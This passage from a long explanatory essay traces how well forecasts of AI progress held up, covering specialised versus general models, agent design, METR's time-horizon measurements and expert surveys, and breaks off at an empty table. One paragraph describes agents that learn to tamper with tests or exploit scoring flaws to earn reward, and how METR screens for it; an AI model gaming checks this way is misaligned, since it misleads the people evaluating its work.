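Mathematics went through the same change within a year. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

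A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI reasoning model each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Both worked in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit. The Olympiad's markers graded Gemini's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's.

The difference between 2024 and 2025 is smaller than it looks. AlphaProof learned partly from problems that a Gemini model had translated into Lean, so the specialised system already depended on a general one. The 2025 Gemini also had extra training on mathematical proofs, and its instructions included general advice on Olympiad problems. The problems also differed between the two years. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of 2024, which only five contestants managed, but neither general model solved the hardest one of 2025.

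Formal proofs also still have an advantage that medal scores don't measure. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, but a person has to read a proof in ordinary language to look for mistakes. A mathematician who needs to be certain may therefore prefer a formal proof, even from a general model.

### Where specialised models kept their lead

Weather forecasting is one of the clearest exceptions. DeepMind's 2023 model GraphCast, trained on about four decades of weather records, could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of the measures DeepMind tested. It had about 37 million parameters, while GPT-3 had nearly 5,000 times as many.

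Language models' usual advantages help little here. Web text contains a lot about storms but hardly any of the detailed measurements of pressure, wind and temperature that a forecast needs. Meteorologists had already collected those in a large, consistent archive, and the next day's weather shows whether a prediction was right. Protein structure prediction favours specialised models for the same reasons. DeepMind's successors to these two systems, GenCast for weather and AlphaFold 3 for proteins, were also specialised.

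Training one model for several tasks can still help within a single field. Microsoft's Aurora was trained on many kinds of atmospheric data, and researchers then fine-tuned it for separate tasks such as predicting air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. Aurora is more general than a model built only to predict pollution but much more specialised than GPT-4, so whether it is evidence for or against specialisation depends on how broadly one defines the field.

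General models helped even in robotics, where a model must also learn to control an arm. In 2023, Google DeepMind took models that had learned from images and text on the web and trained them further on recordings of robots. The resulting model, RT-2, succeeded 62% of the time in situations that were new to it, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had learned mainly from robot data. When someone asked for an extinct animal, RT-2 could pick out a toy dinosaur because it had learned the connection from the web. It still needed specialised data to learn movements, but its general training let it use those movements in more situations.

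### Specialised products built on general models

Businesses in 2026 also specialise their AI systems, usually without training a model from scratch. *Context Matters* uses the example of deciding which account should pay for each item on an invoice. A general model can read the invoice, but it lacks the information that this customer splits the cost of lawn mowing among several properties.

A developer can put such rules in the prompt, or have the system look up similar past invoices and add them. She can fine-tune the model on thousands of old invoices or distil it into a smaller one. She can also give it tools, such as a database of suppliers and a calculator to check the total. *Context Matters* argues for this approach but doesn't measure how well any version works. According to its subtitle, domain-specific AI outperforms foundation models, but the post's definition of domain-specific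 includes even a chatbot built on a foundation model. If the term is that broad, almost every AI product is specialised, and the forecast of specialisation could hardly have been wrong.

It is more useful to consider specialised base models and specialised products separately. The prediction that each industry would need its own base model held up poorly for work that consists mainly of language, reasoning or code. BloombergGPT is the best example: GPT-4 beat it, and general models have improved a great deal since. Forecasters who expected companies to build specialised products were much closer. Fine-tuning, private data and purpose-built tools all remain common, and Minerva had already shown in 2022 how much extra training in one field could improve a general model.

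Raghu, Schmidt and Zaharia were partly right, because they were talking about whole systems. Successful coding assistants, one of their examples of valuable work, do surround a model with specialised software for searching files, editing them and running tests. But they also denied that general models would be the critical component behind all the important products, and in coding assistants the general model usually is. When a laboratory releases a better model, the assistant can improve almost immediately, and so can an invoice system or a legal research tool built on the same model. A flaw in the shared model can spread to all of them just as quickly.

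## Why were AI agents hard to foresee?

Coding assistants are agents because they react to results, for instance by trying again when a test fails. In mid-2022, researchers had two separate ways to build an agent, and neither seemed close to producing one that could do office work.

### Two ways to build an agent

One way to build an agent was reinforcement learning inside a game or simulator. In the purest form of this method, the program starts by acting at random and gradually does more of whatever earns it points. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 from scratch this way, over about 45,000 years of simulated play. The method was hard to apply to office work, which has no simulator to practise in and no running score.

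OpenAI had already tried to extend the method to ordinary computer use. Its Universe platform, released in December 2016, offered more than a thousand games and websites. Programs received them as pixels and controlled them with a virtual keyboard and mouse. A program that presses keys at random may win a point at table tennis, but it will almost never book a flight, so it gets no reward to learn from. OpenAI later abandoned the platform.

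The other way was to start with a language model, which had already learned a lot about everyday life from text, and have it write its actions as text. OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that typed commands to search the web, follow links and quote passages. It learned from recordings of people using the same text-only browser, and then from people's judgments of which of two answers was better. Evaluators preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time.

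Google's SayCan, from April 2022, applied the idea to a robot. For each skill the robot had practised, PaLM estimated how useful it would be as the next step, and a second network estimated the chance that the robot could carry it out from where it stood. The robot multiplied the two numbers and chose the skill with the highest product. For example, if someone asked it to wipe a table, PaLM might give 0.6 to picking up a sponge and 0.3 to going to the sink. If no sponge were within reach, the chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. The products would be 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot would go to the sink first. In a mock kitchen, SayCan planned correctly for 84% of 101 requests and completed 74%.

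In October 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a simple loop that many later agents use in some form. It can be used to answer questions such as whether the Brooklyn Bridge or the Eiffel Tower opened first, and it needs no retraining, only a prompt with a few worked examples.

1. The model writes a short thought: it needs both dates and will start with the bridge.
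2. It writes an action, a search for the Brooklyn Bridge, and the software around the model pauses it there.
3. The software runs the search on Wikipedia and adds the first few sentences of the article to the model's text.
4. The model continues from the longer text. It notes that the bridge opened in 1883 and writes a search for the Eiffel Tower.
5. The software adds the opening of that article. The model finds the date 1889 and writes a final action that gives its answer, the Brooklyn Bridge.

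If a search finds no article, the software lists similar titles that the model can try. On household tasks in a text-only simulation, ReAct succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 37% for a system trained on about 100,000 demonstrations of each kind of task. On a mock shopping site, ReAct bought the right item 40% of the time, while expert shoppers managed 60%.

A forecaster who read the ReAct paper in late 2022 had good reason to expect language models to overtake game-trained agents at practical tasks. But the paper's tasks were short and set in simple text environments, so she could not have known how soon the loop of reasoning and acting would work for a job that takes a person all afternoon.

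### AutoGPT and the missing pieces

The first popular attempt at such an agent worked badly. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT. It had GPT-4 split a goal into smaller tasks, carry one out, save the result and decide what to do next, with little human help. Within weeks it was one of the most popular projects on GitHub. Users found that it often repeated the same search or forgot what it had already finished, and they paid for every call to the model.

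Formal tests gave the same impression. In July 2023, WebArena tested agents on realistic copies of websites. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%. That October, SWE-bench tested whether models could fix real bugs from public software projects, and Anthropic's Claude 2 fixed about 2% of them.

GPT-4 could do many of the individual steps. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, makes the same point about later agents in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Those agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. Small error rates compound over a long task, as in the ten-step calculation above. Models had also learned mostly from finished documents, which rarely show an author making a mistake and correcting it.

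Better scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools, solved part of the problem in 2024. SWE-agent, a scaffold from a Princeton group, let a model search a project and open files 100 lines at a time, and it rejected any edit that broke the code's syntax. With it, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo fixed 12.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench. The same model had fixed 1.3% when it received some of the relevant files and had to write the whole correction in one go, so the earlier score understated what it could do by a factor of nearly ten.

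### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

A scaffold lets a model act, but the model still needs practice. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to give o1 that practice, and previewed the model in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published its method.

The model attempts the same problem several times, with some randomness, and a program checks each final answer. An attempt gets a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek's method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

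advantage = (r − m) / s

Here m is the average of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every word choice in the correct attempts a little more likely and those in the wrong attempts a little less likely, without anyone having to write an example solution.

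If all eight attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while a model that solves it one time in a thousand has a 0.8% chance. This helps explain why reinforcement learning failed on ordinary computer tasks in 2016 and why it worked so well a few years later. By then, training on text had produced models that sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning could make them succeed often. R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without worked solutions, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a 2024 American mathematics competition.

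The two approaches of 2022 turned out to be complementary, so a forecaster who extended the trend in either one alone would have missed what happened when developers combined them.

Code suits this training particularly well. A developer can take an old bug from a public project, hide the fix, let an agent attempt its own and run the project's tests. The tests often finish within minutes, public projects supply a huge number of bugs, and failed attempts do no harm because they run in a disposable copy. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, contrasts coding and mathematics with work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

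### How METR measures agents

Since 2025, the best-known measure of agents has been METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. One way to write the curve is

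P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic, with the same S-shape as in the capabilities index described earlier, and its horizontal axis is the logarithm of task length. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR compares its human testers to new hires, who lack the background knowledge of someone already on the project.

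In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from November that year, had one of 320 minutes. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(320/60) = 2.4

Nine months is about 273 days, so the horizon doubled about every 113 days. METR's own estimates use more models and depend heavily on where the trend starts.

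| Models released | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The choice of doubling time greatly affects a forecast. Starting from a horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling time of 196 days leads to a horizon of about 19 hours a year later, while 89 days leads to about 92 hours. In March 2026, METR also corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

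*METR Time Horizons* estimates that recent growth has been about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributes the increase to reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* also suggests that the speed-up could be a one-time gain, worth less than a year of progress on the older trend.

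The scale may also exaggerate the speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1 one of about 40 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), so most of that tenfold gain fell in the easy range, while the growth from 60 to 320 minutes in 2025 fell outside it.

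Another check gives more support to the trend than to the individual horizons. METR treats its figures for how long tasks take people as exact, although many come from a few successful attempts, and it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that affects every task equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. But the slope would also change if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test.

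### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

A success rate of 50% is too low for most jobs, so a forecaster also needs to know how quickly reliability falls as tasks get longer. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task (measured in human time), like a radioactive atom that may decay at any moment. The chance of success is then

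P = 2^(−t/h)

Setting P to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks should therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. For 99% reliability, tasks would have to take less than a minute.

Ord's model fitted METR's early data fairly well but fits later agents badly. The table uses METR's older set of tasks. Most of the figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

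| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 28 min | 20 min |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than tripled while the 80% horizon grew by about a third. A company that needed reliable work would have seen much less progress in those months than METR's main chart showed.

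The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, it would have succeeded in all six on only about one task in 64. Agents seem to be able to do some tasks and not others, whereas in Ord's model they fail at random moments in all of them.

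The measured 80% horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) explains that they come from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizons, so better results on very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon, even if the agent has become no worse at short tasks. All four measured values lie within Fithian's flat range, where a small change in success could change the horizon greatly. The evidence is enough to reject 0.32 as a fixed ratio, but not to show exactly how far reliability lagged.

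### The agents that didn't join the workforce

By early 2025, some forecasts were too optimistic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, gave filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms as examples of tasks for agents. A year later, Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this had happened. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, once spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the industry had been overpredicting and that "the Decade of the Agent" was more accurate than the year of the agent.

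Newport is right about office work in general but too harsh about programming. He writes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become adept in previous years and that the industry wrongly expected the same skill to spread to other jobs. But both agents were new in 2025. Anthropic first released Claude Code in February, and OpenAI released its Codex agent in May, reusing the name of its 2021 model. By September, Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year. Altman wrote "may" and gave no probability, so his prediction is hard to grade. It was much too broad, though one profession, programming, did change substantially.

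A more detailed forecast got this difference right. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress. It predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants but few people would use them, while coding agents would begin to transform programming. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judges both predictions broadly correct and says coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than expected.

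*AI 2027* still predicted faster progress than occurred. It expected agents to fix 85% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Progress averaged about 65% of the predicted pace across its categories of measurable predictions. That figure comes from the forecasters' own grading, but they published each prediction beside its result.

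Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, discusses a similar miss. He had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling because laboratories were about to greatly expand reinforcement learning. If those arguments were right, the 50% horizon might have reached 8 hours by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had still been about 50% faster than the historical rate, so he was right that it would speed up, but he had considered a much larger speedup plausible.

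### Why computer use lagged behind coding

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that the same version of Claude scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified but only 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks on which people score about 72%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large.

A coding agent works almost entirely with text. An agent that uses a website the way a person does has to work out from a picture of the page which button to press and where it is, then check whether the page responded. The internet contains enormous amounts of code but very few recordings of people explaining each click, so before reinforcement learning began, models had much less data for learning to use websites than for learning to code.

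Checking the result of a web task is also harder than checking code. A test can show within seconds whether a function sorts a list correctly, but whether a hotel booking is good depends on the traveller's tastes, budget and plans. Developers can build imitation websites that check simple goals automatically, but real sites change their layouts and require logins. Mistakes can also be costly. While a programmer can discard a bad edit, a traveller may not get a refund for a room in the wrong city.

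One reader of Newport's essay also suggested a commercial reason. Coding agents appeal to executives who want to cut costs across a company, while a booking assistant mainly helps individual consumers. This probably influenced where developers invested, but it doesn't explain why the products they released struggled with menus.

The lag was shorter than the failures of 2025 suggested. In September that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% on OSWorld, four times what the company's model had scored eleven months earlier. An agent that fails two tasks in five still cannot replace a human assistant, but anyone who concluded from ChatGPT Agent's fourteen minutes that computer use was many years away would have overlooked how quickly agents were improving.

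### Agents in late 2026

In early 2026, forecasts again turned out too low. On 14 January, a METR researcher made predictions for the rest of the year. A month later, the researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that those for software engineering already felt much too conservative. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks and too few remained to show its limit.

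In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This makes the predicted slowdown hard to test on the chart, since an agent with a 20-hour horizon and one with a 60-hour horizon would both solve nearly all the tasks.

The critic Gary Marcus objected that this limit applies only at 50% success. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if one demands 80% or 95% success. His point is sound and matters for many practical uses, although METR says that measuring 99% reliability would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

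Cheating makes long horizons even harder to interpret. An agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests or exploit a flaw in the scoring. METR searches its results for such cases with language models, keywords and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Suppose an agent solves a task properly in three of six attempts, cheats in two and fails in one. Its success rate is 50% if the cheating counts as failure, 75% if METR leaves those attempts out, and 83% if they count as successes. Choices like this can change the result considerably when only a few tasks determine the longest horizons. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the older set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, so one or two more successes could raise a horizon significantly.

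On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

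These results partly answer a complaint about the original measure. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that we can learn almost nothing about real jobs from tasks that are scored automatically, involve no other people and carry little penalty for mistakes. METR itself had found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. But Witkin's claim is too strong, since coding agents became useful in practice while their horizons were rising.

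OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own, so the tests can be compared with real work.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of just under an hour in March and about 2 hours 20 minutes in October. The horizon doubled roughly every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, but the October figure is only about a seventh of 16 hours. The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 17 in October. Those estimates are much less reliable because they lie far below the task lengths in the table.

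In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses this kind of company data to argue that real work is much messier than METR's tests and that the gap is widening, especially at 80% success. The rough fit supports his point about reliability but shows a much smaller difference in growth at 50% success. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents as the models improved, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If researchers began delegating harder work, the figures understate the improvement.

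Even within one company, agents' success depended heavily on the task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, so the advantages of code evidently don't extend to every kind of programming.

METR has also tried measuring agents by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a training method that volunteers had refined many times. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% gain. With budgets of up to $10,000, GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. METR estimated that agents were cheaper than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model.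 The estimated cost of human work is very uncertain, but it includes work on the many ideas that failed, which is left out when a test contains only solvable tasks.

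## Did capabilities arrive in the expected order?

AI agents could fix real software bugs before they could reliably book a hotel room, although most people would find the booking far easier. Forecasters have often misjudged which abilities would come first, even when they were roughly right about how fast AI would improve overall.

### What people expected to be hard

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined those skills so thoroughly that people don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so people find it hard. Anyone forecasting from this observation, now known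 as Moravec's paradox, would have expected machines to do algebra long before they folded clothes.

In 2013, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, named three bottlenecks to automation: handling objects in cluttered places, creativity, and social skills such as negotiation and care. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They fitted a statistical model to ratings of what each job requires, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 American occupations. The model gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance and landscape gardeners a 95% chance of becoming automatable, perhaps within a decade or two, compared with about 4% for writers and software developers.

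These probabilities are for whole jobs, so a chatbot that writes passable prose doesn't prove the figure for writers wrong. But the ranking was close to backwards as a guide to which abilities would come first. Language models now write prose and code every day, while people still do most of the cooking and gardening. The general warning about handling objects held up well, but the model apparently scored cooking and gardening as routine work that this bottleneck hardly affected.

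### The dates that experts gave

The AI Impacts surveys contain a much longer list of expectations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 about when 32 milestones would become feasible. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) put almost the same questions to a new sample and got 738 responses.

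| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players on new levels | 2019 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 2027 | No confirmed case |
| Write simple Python code | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
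| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | 2032 | No confirmed case |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2037 | Disputed |

The 2016 forecasts come from the survey paper's table of medians, which combines two ways of asking each question. The 2022 forecasts, and the outcomes up to 2023, come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which seems to use only one of them. This choice changes the dates by a few years. With Alexander's method, the 2016 forecast for Python is 2026 instead of 2024, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts the 2022 forecast for Python at about 2027 instead of 2025. DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best human scored 90.

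In 2016, the researchers expected robots to fold laundry about four years before AI could write a good school essay, and 28 years before it could match the best Putnam contestants. AI did both before robots could fold laundry. If the researchers had followed Moravec's paradox, they would have put these three in the right order.

The 2022 survey barely puts the milestones in order. In Alexander's table, 16 of the 32 milestones have a median date of 2027, five years after the survey. These include folding laundry, matching the best Putnam contestants and winning at poker, even though AI had already beaten leading poker professionals in 2019. Respondents may have defaulted to five years for anything that sounded difficult but not extraordinary.

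A third survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), got answers from 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, after the release of GPT-4. The researchers still expected machines to be able to do an electrician's work before a mathematician's. They expected a machine to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home in about 2040, produce publishable theorems in about 2045, and solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2050.

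The survey also asked some respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common choice with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, health care with 56, management with 49 and the arts with 39. Nobody can grade these answers yet, because they concern full automation. A sensible argument for putting computer and mathematical jobs last is that somebody has to build the machines that automate everything else. Programming was one of the first professions that AI agents changed substantially, but it could still be among the last to be fully automated.

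### How a correct average can hide a wrong order

When Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts in June 2023, he concluded that the experts had been about right on average. He counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later. By the dates in his table, eight were late, but three of those were late by a year or less, so his conclusion still holds.

The milestones AI reached earlier than expected all involved language, code or images. It could write Python, transcribe speech, answer open-ended questions, answer questions with no agreed answer, explain a computer's moves in a game, and turn a video into a three-dimensional scene. Five milestones were overdue, four of which involved games or robots. AI had not yet folded laundry as fast as a shop worker, matched human phone-banking staff, beaten the best players at Angry Birds or StarCraft II, or beaten novices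 at half of a set of Atari games after only 20 minutes of practice. DeepMind's AlphaStar had reached StarCraft's top league in 2019, but the milestone required beating the very best players.

A forecast can get the average date right and the order wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose an expert predicts laundry robots for 2020, a game-playing system for 2023 and AI-written essays for 2026. If the essays come in 2020, the game-playing system in 2023 and the robots in 2026, her average date is right but her order is backwards. A school that relied on her forecast would have six years less than it expected to rethink homework.

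Levermore (2023) found slight evidence that the 2016 experts knew which areas of AI would advance fastest. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, and the score rose to 0.31 when he randomly reassigned the forecasts among the milestones. The forecasts were also close on pace. They implied that about 9 of the 32 milestones would happen by February 2023, and Levermore judged that 10 had. The score would have been worse if the experts had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to arrive 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

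The shuffled forecasts are a weak standard of comparison, though, because they keep all the experts' confident predictions and attach them to the wrong tasks. A fairer comparison is a forecaster who knows nothing about the order and gives every milestone the same probability. If she chose 28%, which matches the 9 milestones the experts expected, her Brier score would be

(0.28 − 0.31)² + 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.21

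This is the same as the experts' score, so by this measure, their views about which tasks were easier barely improved their score. Levermore rounded the experts' probabilities down, which probably worsened their score slightly, so they may have had a small advantage.

The 2022 panel did worse on order. Alexander found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks it expected soonest and those that AI achieved first. He also reports that nine milestones came early and none late, but none could have been late, because he graded the forecasts a year after the survey and the earliest median date was 2024. ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey closed, is stronger evidence that milestones came early. Alexander's judges decided that it reached five of them, for which the experts' median forecasts had been four, five, five, nine and ten years.

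Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. Six years passed between the two surveys, but the typical predicted date moved back by three years. If experts always say that a moderately hard task is five to ten years away, they will look prescient when they happen to be asked at the right time. The surveys also contain a contradiction about order that supports his suspicion. In 2023, the researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

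### Kokotajlo's scenario

Some forecasters did much better by thinking about how one technology would lead to the next. In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story describing each year from 2022 to 2026. He expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, which would then learn to write notes to themselves before answering. Developers would also combine models into "bureaucracies", in which one model calls on others and checks their work. For 2025, he wrote that making models bigger would no longer be fashionable and that developers would make them run longer before answering. He expected useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026.

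That sequence closely matches what happened, from chatbots through reasoning models to agents. In an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo said he had simply asked what the obvious next step would be at each stage, and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. This method helps with forecasting order because some abilities depend on others. For example, a model can't usefully check another model's work until it can follow instructions.

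Kokotajlo's worst misses mostly concerned things outside the models. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it grew worse, and companies built new chip factories more slowly than he had imagined. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not in 2024 as in his story. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda and censorship that would split the internet into separate systems for rival political groups. He now says he basically got this wrong, although he remains unsure how much influence bots have because the people who run them don't publish their results. Propaganda depends on what governments and companies choose to do as well as on what AI can do, so this forecast is a weaker test of his views about capabilities.

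He expected AI to play Diplomacy at an expert level in 2025, but Meta's Cicero did so in 2022. He notes that Cicero's opponents didn't know they were playing against a machine, and that they might have been able to exploit it if they had.

Although he got the order of the products right, he was also wrong about one of the main steps between them, which was how agents would learn. He thought developers would combine language models with reinforcement learning by having the models play video games, but developers mostly used coding, mathematics and web research. Training and running models on video games was expensive because a model has to process a constant stream of images, and few customers would have paid extra for a chatbot that could play Minecraft.

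A reader who graded the scenario in 2025 found 35 predictions for the years 2022 to 2024.

| Verdict | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The published totals are 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The reader spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact shares don't mean much. The reader thought technical predictions did better than social ones and that the scenario underestimated capabilities.

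Many of the people praising the scenario also work with Kokotajlo. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write *AI 2027*, and Eli Lifland, another member of that project, checked some of the reader's scores. The scenario also gets attention partly because its predictions held up well, while people have mostly forgotten scenarios that failed. But the text has been public since 2021, so anyone can check that it describes the sequence from chatbots to agents.

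### Cotra's predictions for 2026

The most recent test comes from Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model. In January 2026 she chose two tasks in each of five fields, one she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports her 13 August assessment, which she made with considerable help from two AI models.

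| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Status | Task with a 20% chance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
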